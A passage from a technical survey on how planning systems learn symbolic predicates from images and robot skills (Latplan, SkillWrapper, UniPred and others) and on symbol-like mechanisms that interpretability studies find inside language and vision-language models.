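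The new target made the codes more stable under noise, and fewer searches ended without a plan. It had a smaller and uneven effect on the number of correct plans. With the planner's best search method, the total rose from 188 to 213 for the third version and from 248 to 256 for the fourth. The fourth version produced seven more correct plans on Sokoban but four fewer on the 15-puzzle.

### Results on six puzzles

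The other puzzles were an 8-puzzle with handwritten digits, Blocksworld with four computer-rendered cylinders, Sokoban, LightsOut, and a version of LightsOut with swirled pictures. The 8-puzzle and both LightsOut versions had about 5,000 pairs of pictures, and the others had about 20,000. Asai and colleagues set 40 problems for each puzzle, most with shortest solutions of 7 or 14 moves. Because a plan can be correct in the learned model but impossible in the real puzzle, they wrote a program for each puzzle that checked the pictures in every plan.

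The table shows how many plans were valid and how many of those were as short as possible. Blocksworld has no figures for shortest plans, because its goals came from random moves and the shortest solution was unknown.

| Puzzle | Third version: valid | Shortest | Fourth version: valid | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | 39 | 5 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 39 | 4 | 33 | 11 |
| 15-puzzle | 40 | 26 | 32 | 32 |
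| LightsOut | 40 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut with swirl | 40 | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 12 | 39 | 38 |
| Blocksworld | 1 | – | 33 | – |

Learning preconditions backward in time helped most in Blocksworld and Sokoban, though it led to fewer valid plans on the 15-puzzle. Excluding Blocksworld, 75% of the fourth version's valid plans were as short as possible, compared with 46% for the third. The low figures for the 8-puzzle are partly due to the choice of settings, which favoured valid plans over short ones. With settings chosen for short plans, every valid plan for the standard 8-puzzle goal was as short as possible.

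The planner's standard shortcuts also worked on the learned models. They greatly reduced the number of states the planner had to examine, and one cut search time about tenfold. Researchers had developed these shortcuts for problems that people describe, so they could easily have failed on bits that a network invented. Their success is some evidence that the learned propositions are structured like human descriptions, which correct plans alone would not show.

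### Impossible states and the choice of settings

The figures above are the best of 30 settings for each puzzle. In *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning*, Takata and Fukunaga (2023) tried 60 settings on the 8-puzzle, with 20 problems each. Only three led to optimal plans for every problem, and 26 produced no valid plan. Latplan trains without labels, but people need to know the puzzle well enough to recognise a valid plan when they choose which trained model to keep.

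The invalid plans pass through states that cannot exist. In one, an 8-puzzle acquires two zeros and a blurred digit that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6. A real 8-puzzle never allows more than four moves from any state, but in a model learned with one of the weaker settings, the maximum was about 125, averaged over the 20 problems.

Takata and Fukunaga changed the search instead of the learning. Their planner decodes each state into a picture and compares its mix of light and dark pixels with that of the goal picture. Sliding a tile doesn't change this mix, so a state with a very different mix is probably impossible, and the planner avoids it. With deliberately ordinary settings, this raised the number of valid plans out of 20 from 9 to 20 on the 8-puzzle and from 15 to 20 on the 15-puzzle. The method is slow, averaging 8.3 hours for a 15-puzzle, and it does not suit LightsOut, where every move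 changes the amount of light.

The largest gain was on the Towers of Hanoi with four disks and four pegs, where the number of valid plans rose from at most 2 to 20. This puzzle has only 256 states, far fewer than the 15-puzzle, yet Latplan had done badly on it. Asai and colleagues suspect this is partly because the smallest disk seldom appears near the top of a picture, so the autoencoder has few examples from which to learn to encode it there. The difficulty of learning symbols seems to depend more on what the pictures look like than on how many states the puzzle has.

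### The cost of starting with no vocabulary

Latplan's propositions have names such as z36, and people can follow a plan only by looking at the decoded pictures. The goal has to be a picture of one complete state, so a user cannot ask for three particular tiles to be in place and leave the rest open. The bits describe a fixed set of objects, so adding a block to Blocksworld requires retraining from scratch. Latplan would also fail on a rotated digit or one in very different handwriting.

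Other limits come from the training data. Latplan assumes that each picture shows everything that matters and that an action always has the same result. A program with the puzzle's rules built in generated the training pairs by sampling uniformly from all possible moves. A robot exploring by itself would see some states constantly and others never.

Supplying part of the vocabulary removes several of these limits. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026), people provide the names of the predicates and actions, the kinds of object each applies to, and a symbolic description of the first and last states in every sequence. For the states in between, the system receives only pictures, with no record of which actions occurred. It has to learn to describe the pictures in symbols, identify the actions, and work out their preconditions and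 effects.

Errors in one of these three tasks can reinforce errors in the others. Picking a block up from the table looks much like lifting it off another block, and a network that confuses the two may learn wrong operators that make its mistake seem correct. Xi and colleagues therefore run an exact solver on three or four sequences at a time. The solver finds the closest set of states, actions and operators that obeys the rules of planning, and the networks train on this corrected set, much as in abductive learning.

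The learned operators matched the true ones in all six sets of pictures, apart from swaps between interchangeable names. In one set, a Towers of Hanoi with three pegs, the operators were right even though the network misidentified nearly a fifth of the moves. The operators are readable, and because they contain variables, they should apply to any number of blocks, although each puzzle in the experiments had the same objects throughout.

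### Is a discrete code already a symbol?

Many image systems produce discrete codes that were not designed for planning. VQ-VAE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017, computes a vector for each small region of a picture and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list. The picture becomes a grid of entry numbers, such as 417 and 58, which other networks can learn to generate. These numbers resemble symbols in that they are discrete and form larger patterns, but VQ-VAE does not specify what follows from a 417 in the grid or which action would remove it.

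In *STRIPS-WM*, Ajith and Chamzas (2026) tested how much such rules add. Their system encodes each picture with a simplified relative of VQ-VAE. It trains on pictures from before and after an action, together with a number that identifies the action but does not describe it. From 3,000 moves on a real dinner table, it produced 111 codes for 71 arrangements. The codes and the observed moves between them form a map, which Ajith and Chamzas call "still not a symbolic planning model". An exact solver then gives each code a row of 35 true-or-false values and finds an operator for every action, which reduced the 111 codes to 71 distinct states.

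Planning with these operators succeeded every time. Searching the map of bare codes, which relied only on the codes and a record of observed moves, succeeded 93.5% of the time. Two methods that used a network to predict the next code, without explicit preconditions and effects, became much less reliable as plans grew longer.

When the solver only had to account for the observed moves, it found a solution with just two states, and almost any action was possible in either. This solution matched every observed move, but planning with it always failed. As with reasoning shortcuts, unintended meanings also fit the training data. Ajith and Chamzas avoided this by treating an action that never occurred in a state as probably impossible there. In a simulated version of the table, this cut the number of unobserved state-action combinations that the model allowed from 6,864 to 9.

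If two different states get the same code, neither the solver nor new operators can recover the difference. On a small Blocksworld with 16 states, the original Latplan distinguished only two to four. A version that received the action numbers distinguished 13 and solved 67 of 600 problems. Learning new operators for the same 13 states raised the number solved to 113.

People can also use the operators to work out what a proposition means. In the model that Ajith and Chamzas's system learned for Blocksworld, only one action, a placing action, switches on the proposition b8, and only one, a picking action, switches it off. So b8 probably means that a block occupies a certain position. A planner can use b8 without anyone knowing this, since the operators specify what changes it and what it permits. The code 417 can't be used this way until something supplies the rules. But b8 applies only to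 one set of blocks and positions, so a scene with an additional block would need new training data and new propositions.

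## Robots that invent their own predicates

Latplan learned its propositions from moves that a program sampled for it. A robot can make its own moves, and its successes and failures are evidence about which distinctions matter. If the robot can take a bottle from a cupboard only when the door is open, it needs a symbol for the door being open. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) developed this idea into a theory of which symbols a robot needs.

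### The symbols that skills require

The theory assumes the robot already has skills, such as opening a door or picking up a bottle. Each skill is a control program that can start only in certain states of the world, which make up its initiation set. A symbol names both a test that the robot can run on a state and the set of states that pass the test.

In a simple example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. Its sensor data would be very different in a small grid, a large grid and a real room. But once the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, four facts are enough for planning in all three: whether it is near the key, next to the lock, or holding the key, and whether the lock is open.

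To decide whether a plan will work, a planner has to know where each skill can lead. The image of a set of states X under a skill o contains every state the robot might reach by using o somewhere in X:

Im(X, o) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X}

Here P(s′ | s, o) is the probability that o ends in s′ if it starts in s. Suppose a plan consists of n skills and the robot may start anywhere in the set Z₀. The planner computes the image Z₁ of Z₀ under the first skill, then the image Z₂ of Z₁ under the second, and so on. The robot is certain to be able to carry out the plan if and only if

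Z₀ ⊆ I₁, Z₁ ⊆ I₂, …, Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ Iₙ

where Iₖ is the initiation set of the k-th skill and ⊆ means that the first set lies entirely within the second. The goal can be treated as a last skill that does nothing and can start only in a goal state.

Symbols for the initiation sets, with a way to compute images, are therefore sufficient to judge any plan. Konidaris and colleagues argue that they are also necessary, because any other correct test would have to express the same conditions. But which symbols a robot needs depends on its skills. A robot with no skill involving dirty plates does not need the predicate "dirty" unless somebody gives it a goal about dirt.

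Konidaris and colleagues tested the theory on a two-armed robot called Anathema Device. Its task was to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. A switch controlled a light inside the cupboard, which was so bright that the robot could not find the bottle while it was on. The cupboard door, when open, blocked the switch. Suppose the robot stands at the closed cupboard with the bottle inside and the light on. The test then gives these results for three plans:

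| Plan | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Open the cupboard, pick up the bottle | Fails at the second step, because the light is on |
| Open the cupboard, switch off the light, pick up the bottle | Fails at the second step, because the door blocks the switch |
| Switch off the light, open the cupboard, pick up the bottle | Passes |

Nobody had programmed these constraints into the skills. The robot learned its symbols from depth images, map locations and joint positions, and then used them to plan. One of the symbols meant that the cupboard door was open.

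Because real skills sometimes fail, the learned version uses probabilities instead of fixed sets. In a computer game, an agent tried 4,000 randomly chosen skills. From this data it learned classifiers for when each skill could start and probability distributions over where it ended. One jump reached a ledge about half the time. Using 345 learned rules, a standard planner took under a fifth of a second to solve a task requiring at least 42 skills. Some of the rules covered impossible situations, such as climbing down a ladder from inside a concrete block, because the agent had no data from such places.

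The theory is useful only if skills have fairly simple effects. If a skill took every starting state to a different, unrelated end state, its possible end states would have no short description. Konidaris and colleagues therefore concentrate on skills that end in much the same states wherever they start, or that change a few things and leave the rest alone. Their symbols have names like "symbol29". They have no variables, so a symbol for one cupboard door cannot be applied to another.

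### Inventing a predicate after a failure

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, also derive symbols from skills, but they use a foundation model, GPT-5, to name the symbols and judge them from camera images. Their system starts with a set of skills, the types of object each skill applies to, and a signal that shows whether an attempt succeeded. It has no predicates, operators or practice tasks. It repeats four steps:

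1. GPT-5 proposes several sequences of skills, and the system chooses one. It prefers sequences that combine skills in new orders and that should produce a mixture of successes and failures.
2. The robot tries the sequence and records an image before and after each skill.
3. If the current model cannot explain the results, the system invents predicates.
4. It learns the operators again from all the recorded data.

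To learn operators, SkillWrapper replaces particular objects with variables and groups the successful attempts at a skill by what they changed. Picking up a bottle and picking up an apple can then produce a single operator. Each operator's preconditions are the facts that were true before every attempt in its group.

Two situations lead to a new predicate. In one, the model predicts success for two attempts at the same skill, but only one succeeds. In the other, a successful attempt and a failed one appear to have changed the same facts. Checking for the second situation is necessary for skills such as spreading peanut butter on bread. In the experiments, no other skill depended on the bread having peanut butter on it, so no later failure could show that a predicate was missing.

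As an example of the first situation, suppose the robot is in a simulated kitchen and has stacked lettuce on a bare patty but failed to stack it on a patty that already had a bun on top. So far its only precondition for stacking is that it holds the object.

| Attempt | Holding the lettuce | Top of patty clear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare patty | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Patty under a bun | Yes | No | Failure |

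The precondition was true both times, so the model wrongly predicted two successes. SkillWrapper shows GPT-5 the images from before the two attempts and asks for one new predicate that could explain the difference. In the experiments it produced top_surface_clear, meaning that no other object is resting on this one. The main parts of the learned operator were:

- stack(x, y)
- preconditions: holding(x), top_surface_clear(x), top_surface_clear(y)
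- effects: stacked_on(x, y) and hand_empty become true; holding(x) and top_surface_clear(y) become false

A predicate that explains two attempts may be useless for the rest, so the system scores it on all of them. GPT-5 judges whether the new predicate holds in the recorded images, and the system learns trial operators that include it. The score is the share of attempts whose success or failure these operators explain. Suppose five of ten stacking attempts succeeded. Without the new predicate, the model predicts that all ten succeed and is right about five. If the new predicate also explains four of the failures, the score is 0.9. The threshold in the kitchen was 0.6, so the system would keep the predicate.

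As defined in the published algorithm, this score does not measure how much a predicate improves the model. If eight of the ten attempts had succeeded, even an irrelevant predicate would score at least 0.8 and pass. Collecting a balanced mix of successes and failures makes this less likely.

Yang and colleagues prove that once SkillWrapper has resolved every conflict of these two kinds, its model agrees with the outcome of every recorded attempt. This result holds even if GPT-5 misreads some images, so it does not guarantee that the predicates mean what their names suggest. They also prove that the model's expected error shrinks toward zero as the robot collects more data, but this second proof assumes GPT-5 judges every predicate correctly.

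### Results in a kitchen and on two robots

The kitchen had six objects and five skills. Easy problems needed at most 7 steps and hard ones at most 15. For impossible problems, the right answer was that no plan exists. On solvable problems, a system could try several plans before the attempt counted as a failure.

| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
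| The simulator's own predicates | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without its rules for choosing sequences | 76.0% | 24.0% | 80% |
| Foundation model chooses each action | 46.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| Foundation model invents predicates in batches | 23.3% | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

The second row is the best evidence that inventing predicates helps. The simulator's eight predicates were designed to describe every state, but none meant that an object had nothing on top of it, so the planner kept trying to pull objects from the bottom of a stack. The last column means little by itself, because a system that can hardly plan anything will also find no plan for an impossible problem.

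Inventing too many predicates also causes trouble. When GPT-5 proposed them in batches, the operators ended up with so many unnecessary preconditions that planning usually failed. SkillWrapper sometimes had a milder form of this problem. In one case, an extra predicate for being on the cutting board split the data into groups so small that facts that were true only by coincidence remained as preconditions.

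SkillWrapper was tested on a real robot arm with a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge. It learned in three small scenes, each with only some of the objects, and solved 76.7% of the problems in those scenes. Operators written by an expert solved 66.7%, and a foundation model that chose each action solved 46.7%. In a larger scene with all five objects, SkillWrapper needed an average of 4.0 plans per problem, while the expert's operators needed 5.3. It recognised 66.7% of the impossible problems, and the expert's operators recognised 46.7%.

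Yang and colleagues suggest that a foundation model may judge predicates better if it proposed them itself. But with only five problems per set and three runs, the difference from the expert is weak evidence. On a second robot, which had two arms and spread peanut butter on bread, SkillWrapper overtook all the other methods within five rounds of learning.

People checked GPT-5's judgements against the images. On the single-arm robot, GPT-5 was right 86.7% of the time, averaged over six predicates. All the errors were in two predicates, holding and gripper_empty, which it judged correctly in only 60% of images, so at least 40% of images produced a false fact. The sponge caused these errors, probably because its colour was close to the background's. On the two-armed robot, accuracy was 98.5% overall and 88.3% for the predicate that peanut butter is on the knife.

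The experiments took about 9,300 calls to GPT-5 and cost $96.59. An open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged predicates about as well as GPT-5 in a small test but was much less reliable at inventing them.

### What other systems start with

The batch method in the table of kitchen results was an adaptation of pix2pred, a system by Ashay Athalye and colleagues. Pix2pred uses a foundation model to propose predicates and then searches for a useful subset. It starts with predicates that describe the goals and a set of training tasks, but the SkillWrapper experiments provided neither. The adaptation's score of 1.7% on hard problems shows how much the method depends on these inputs, not how well pix2pred works in its intended setting.

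*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, a system that trains a neural classifier for each predicate instead of using a foundation model to judge it. A language model first predicts which skills make a predicate true or false. If it predicts that placing a toy in a box makes in_box true, UniPred labels images from before the action "false" and images from after it "true", then trains a classifier on them. If the classifier cannot fit these labels, the prediction was probably wrong, so UniPred gives the language model the training error and has it predict again.

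In seven simulated and real domains, UniPred succeeded two to four times as often as methods based only on prompting. It learned three to four times faster than methods without a language model. It can also express conditions on a whole group of objects, such as that no toy remains on the table. But people have to provide demonstrations, goal predicates, predicates for properties that never change, and a model of how each action changes the state.

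All these systems assume that the world changes only when the robot acts. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also models processes that continue by themselves, such as a jug filling under a tap. Each process has a condition that starts it, a condition that must stay true until it finishes, an effect, and a probability distribution for the delay before the effect. While water heats, the planner can have the robot wait or chop vegetables. After a failure such as spilled water, the system revises its model and plans again. It performed better than several alternatives in five simulated environments and could plan for more objects than it had trained on.

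| System | What people supply besides skills | How a predicate gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| SkillWrapper | Object types and a success signal | A foundation model looks at the image |
| Pix2pred | Goal predicates and training tasks | A foundation model looks at the image |
| UniPred | Demonstrations, goal and fixed predicates, a model of the actions | A classifier trained on the demonstrations |
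| ExoPredicator | Basic predicates, a model of the robot's own actions, one or two demonstrations | A short program queries a vision-language model |

### A comparison with end-to-end models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It has no separate predicates, operators or planner. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a VLA called π0 with a neuro-symbolic system on a simulated Towers of Hanoi that uses blocks instead of disks.

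The neuro-symbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of moving one block. People had labelled the moves and linked the demonstrations into a map of possible transitions, from which a solver worked out the planning operators. Separate networks learned to find the blocks and control the arm. Duggan and colleagues trained π0 on 300 longer demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks. One version received only the instruction to play Towers of Hanoi, while the other received the right move at each step from a perfect planner.

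| | π0 alone | π0 with a planner | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three blocks | 34.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Four blocks, not in training | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |

The gap on three blocks may have little to do with planning. The puzzle takes seven moves, so a robot that succeeds at each move 87% of the time will finish about 38% of games (0.87⁷). At 99% per move, it will finish 93%. Both figures are close to the results, although π0's failures were not spread evenly over the game. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements. The version of π0 with a planner never finished a game despite receiving correct instructions, so better planning alone would not have helped it.

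The four-block puzzle is a better test of what the systems learned. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the movements for three blocks, even when the planner's instructions were to put the first block somewhere else. The neuro-symbolic system could plan the four-block puzzle because its operators did not depend on examples of it.

The test suited a planner, since Towers of Hanoi has a few exact rules. Duggan and colleagues also used only one VLA, and the standard training code applied a conversion meant for a different kind of movement data, though they found that switching it off did not change the overall pattern. Even if the VLA succeeded as often as the planner, the two would probably still differ greatly in training time and energy.

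Other work combines the two approaches. *NS-VLA* (2026) adds an explicit plan of basic actions to a VLA. On a real arm it succeeded in 60% of 100 trials, compared with 40% for a VLA without such a plan. *SkipVLA* (2026) uses classical planning to replace some of a VLA's steps. In three pick-and-place tasks on a real robot, it raised the success rate and cut the energy per trial by 29.1% with one VLA and 52.4% with another. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents on household tasks in two simulators. A small model that identified the relevant facts and left planning to a symbolic search outscored a much larger, freely reasoning model by 35.5 points in one simulator and 73.4 in the other.

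### The case against relying on predicates

The systems that invent predicates leave much of the difficult work to people. SkillWrapper's robots used hand-built motion planning programs, scanned 3D models of the objects, and in some cases recorded movements, such as wiping a plate. Anathema Device found door handles using printed markers. A new predicate cannot supply a movement that no skill provides, and the Towers of Hanoi results show how much depends on accurate movement.

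Perception limits which predicates SkillWrapper can invent, as well as their accuracy. Its instructions to GPT-5 allow only predicates that are visible in an image and rule out ones such as whether an object is within reach. The system would therefore have no suitable predicate for a skill that fails because a jar is too heavy or a lid is stuck. Like Latplan, it also assumes a complete view and predictable actions.

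End-to-end models avoid a fixed vocabulary and, like Brooks's robots, act without an explicit model of the world. They have also improved quickly. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise an existing VLA's success rate from 17.3% to 97.6% on the long tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tests, and from 31.9% to 90.0% on six tasks from another set. Low scores on long tasks are therefore not a permanent weakness of these models. But these tests do not show whether the improved model could solve a longer version of a puzzle it had practised, as the neuro-symbolic system did with four blocks.

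An end-to-end model may also contain information that a planner could use. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to read the states of objects and actions from the internal activations of OpenVLA, another VLA. They fed these readings to a symbolic control system that used them to monitor the robot as it worked. People still chose which states to look for, but the network had learned to represent them without a separate list of predicates.

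## Symbol-like mechanisms that form inside language models

Classifiers can read the states of objects from OpenVLA's activations, but this does not show that the network reasons with those states. A stronger test is to change the activations and check whether the output changes as a symbolic account predicts. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on Llama3-70B, an open-weight language model. The tests revealed groups of components that together work much like a short symbolic program, although nobody designed them to.

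### Attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. The vectors pass through many layers, each of which adds to them. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one token's position to another. At every position it computes three smaller vectors: the query, the key and the value.

To update a position, the head scores each position it can draw on by multiplying the first position's query by the other's key. It turns the scores into weights, as a classifier turns its scores into probabilities, so higher scores give larger weights. It then adds up the positions' values, each multiplied by its weight.

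In an attention head, the queries and keys determine which tokens information comes from, and the values determine what that information is. A head can therefore compare two tokens for a match and then pass on something other than the tokens themselves, such as the position of one of them.

### Completing a pattern in three stages

Yang and colleagues used the ABA and ABB patterns from the 1999 study of infants. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, such as

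cup ^ salt ^ cup
moon ^ desk ^ moon
fish ^ lamp ^

The right continuation is "fish". The tokens came at random from the model's vocabulary, so associations between words were no help. Llama3-70B gave the right answer 95% of the time. According to Yang and colleagues, it does so in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act on the third token of each example. At the second "cup", the query matches the key of the first "cup". The value that the head brings back mostly concerns the position of the match, not the word. The vector for the second "cup" now records that this token has the same role as the first item, role A. The same happens at the second "moon".
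2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act on the final ^ mark. They draw on the third token of both examples, where the model has recorded role A, and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the token that has role A in the unfinished example and copy it to the output. That token is "fish".

If the examples had followed the ABB pattern, the third token would have matched the second, and the last stage would have retrieved "lamp". Yang and colleagues compare this stage to dereferencing, in which a program follows an address to the data stored there.

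### Telling a token from its role

The evidence for these stages comes mainly from patching, which means copying activations from one prompt into the model while it processes another. The two prompts have to differ in the right way. In this shortened example, each prompt has one complete pattern instead of two.

| | Prompt that receives the activations | Prompt that supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Complete example | cup salt cup | salt cup cup |
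| Unfinished example | fish lamp | lamp fish |
| Right answer | fish | fish |

In both prompts, the third token is "cup" and the right answer is "fish". If the copied activations carry only tokens, the model should still answer "fish" to the first prompt. If they carry the role "same as the second item", it should answer "lamp", which is wrong for both prompts.

A second pair of prompts tests the opposite case. Both follow ABA, but one ends with "fish lamp" and the other with "lamp fish". Copying a role should not change the answer, while copying a token should change it from "fish" to "lamp".

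Yang and colleagues measured how far each patch moved the model toward the new answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score. If the new answer, "lamp", was 5 points behind "fish" before the patch and 1 point ahead afterwards, the effect is 6. Role effects appeared in the early layers at the third token of each example, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. Token effects appeared in later layers, also at the end of the prompt.

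Other measurements supported this account. The heads drew information from the positions it predicts. In prompts that gave the same tokens different roles, the outputs of the first two groups of heads were similar mainly when the role was the same, while those of the retrieval heads were similar when the token was the same. As Yang and colleagues switched off more of the highest-scoring heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, it fell to zero only once almost all the heads were off.

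The symbolic induction heads were largely separate from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. But they were nearly the same heads other researchers had already found to produce "function vectors", which represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. They may therefore be part of a general mechanism for learning from examples, rather than one specific to patterns like ABA.

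### What makes the mechanism form

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task, with one complete example per prompt. They computed the average vector at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. They could then exchange one rule for the other:

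new vector = old vector − average for ABA + average for ABB

They made this change in every layer and left the tokens unchanged. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high flip rate means the model represents the rule in much the same way for all tokens and its answer depends on this representation.

| What varied | Least diverse training | More diverse training |
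|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Tokens tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

The result for tokens tied to one role is the most informative. If some tokens occur only as A and all the others only as B, the network can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the earlier tokens. All these networks did almost perfectly on new prompts of the kind they had trained on, so accuracy on those prompts would not have revealed the difference. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the tokens, networks with a small vocabulary and strong ties between tokens and roles failed. The networks trained on 200 examples are weaker evidence, because they had not learned to answer new prompts at all. The ten rules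 also used patterns of five tokens instead of three, so the number of rules was not the only thing that changed in that comparison.

Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might help it handle symbols. One version had separate weights for every position, and another used a single vector as query, key and value. Both reached a flip rate of 100%. A third, which replaced the multiplication of queries and keys with a small network, reached about 90%. Even a plain multilayer network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to learn the task.

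Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data matters more than the architecture. Their results support this for the features they removed, but network size also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50, a standard 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer transformer already had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the statistical shortcut that the larger one used first.

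Their transformers also differed from Llama in how they applied the rule. They had symbol abstraction heads, but not the symbolic induction heads or the retrieval heads. Instead, they stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces of the vector at the end of the prompt. The output layer read only one of these subspaces. For one rule, the right token was already in that subspace, and for the other, the network rotated the vector to move the right token into it. Similar behaviour, even identical flip rates, therefore does not show that two networks use the same mechanism. Li and Webb do not know how the plain network applies the rule.

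### Indexing the objects in a picture

Vision-language models have to solve the binding problem for pictures by attaching each colour to the right shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B does this. They gave the model a picture and an unfinished caption, such as "This is an image with a red square and a".

The model completes the caption in two steps. Heads in layers 18 to 21 compute the position of the object that the caption has not yet mentioned. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then retrieve the object's colour and shape from the part of the picture at that position. Assouel and colleagues call the result of the first step a position ID. It works as an index because it picks out an object without describing it.

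They tested this with pictures of four objects and questions about the colour of one of them. For every pair of positions, they calculated the average difference between the keys at the two positions. Adding this difference to one object's keys and subtracting it from the other's swapped their indices without changing the picture. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model name the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

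The indices are weaker when objects share colours or shapes. Assouel and colleagues tried to repair them by replacing the vector at the end of the caption with the average vector from pictures where the objects had less in common and the missing object was in the same place.

| Grid of objects | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
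| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so weak indices cause some of the errors. But it also gave the model the position of the right object. The remaining errors may have occurred because the average vector was a poor substitute or because something else goes wrong when the model retrieves the features.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traced the source of the indices in five models. Most of the information comes from the vision encoder, the network that turns the picture into vectors for the language model. This information is spread over the background as well as the objects. In pictures with three squares in a row, swapping the vectors for two squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the vectors for the whole strips of the picture around them did.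 When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order, the language model partly rebuilt it.

Cui and colleagues also strengthened this information in everyday photographs containing many objects. Accuracy on questions such as whether one object was to the left of another rose from 53% to 72% for a small Gemma model and from 60% to 82% for a small Qwen model. When they strengthened random directions instead, accuracy rose to only 57% for Gemma and 65% for Qwen. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers chose the strength separately for each picture, but they report that the gains persisted when they fixed it in advance.

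Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, explain why objects that share features interfere with one another. A model that represents a green T as "green" plus "T" can recognise combinations it has never seen. But a green L and a red T then each match part of the description, and the model's attention goes mainly to such near matches. A separate code for every combination would avoid this interference but would not help with new combinations. People have the same difficulty when they see a crowded display only briefly, and they overcome it by attending to one object at a time.

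In a similar approach, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to write down the coordinates, colour and shape of each object before answering. After training on pictures with up to 10 objects, these models could count 11 to 15 objects. Models trained to answer immediately did well on the smaller numbers, but their accuracy fell to 0% on the larger ones. On photographs, both kinds of model struggled even with 10 or fewer objects. The method also needed training examples with the coordinates already written out, which are hard to produce for tasks in general.

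### How much like symbols are they?

A network that handles only two very simple rules, ABA and ABB, may need only an internal yes-or-no signal. A high flip rate shows that such a signal exists and affects the answer, but not that the network could bind any value to any role in a long argument.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, offer broader evidence. Smolensky, one of the authors, had not shown in 1990 that a network would learn to use his tensor products. McCoy and colleagues trained a simple model to reproduce a network's internal vectors with the formula

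W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each filler f is multiplied by its role r, and W and b only stretch, rotate and shift the result. They then put the output of this formula into the network in place of its own vectors. The network's behaviour changed little. They found this kind of structure in seven language models, and tested one of them in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

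They could also edit a sentence by changing a role, so that after reading "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject when the data used to fit the formula contained the word only in other roles. This answers much of the old complaint that a designer had to supply the vectors. But the researchers still proposed the roles, and a close fit does not rule out other descriptions of the same vectors.

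The variables in Llama are also only approximate. Its first two groups of heads mainly represent roles, but their outputs retain some information about the tokens, whereas a variable's name in a conventional program doesn't depend on its value. Yang and colleagues suggest that the retained information could help explain why models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the form of the argument is the same.

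Whether a role vector is a symbol in Newell and Simon's sense depends on which of their conditions one emphasises. It does designate something within the machine's own memory, as in list processing. Given role A, the retrieval heads reach "fish", and the answer depends on which token is there. Griffiths and colleagues similarly compare attention with the memory addressing of ordinary computers.

But Newell and Simon also required that a symbol be able to designate any expression, and that the system be able to alter its expressions freely. These experiments don't show that Llama can make role A stand for a whole pattern or a procedure. Later steps can read the vectors for earlier tokens but cannot rewrite them. The vectors also vary continuously, whereas a symbol is a discrete pattern. Moving a vector only part of the way from one role to the other would show whether the model switches between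 them abruptly or gradually.

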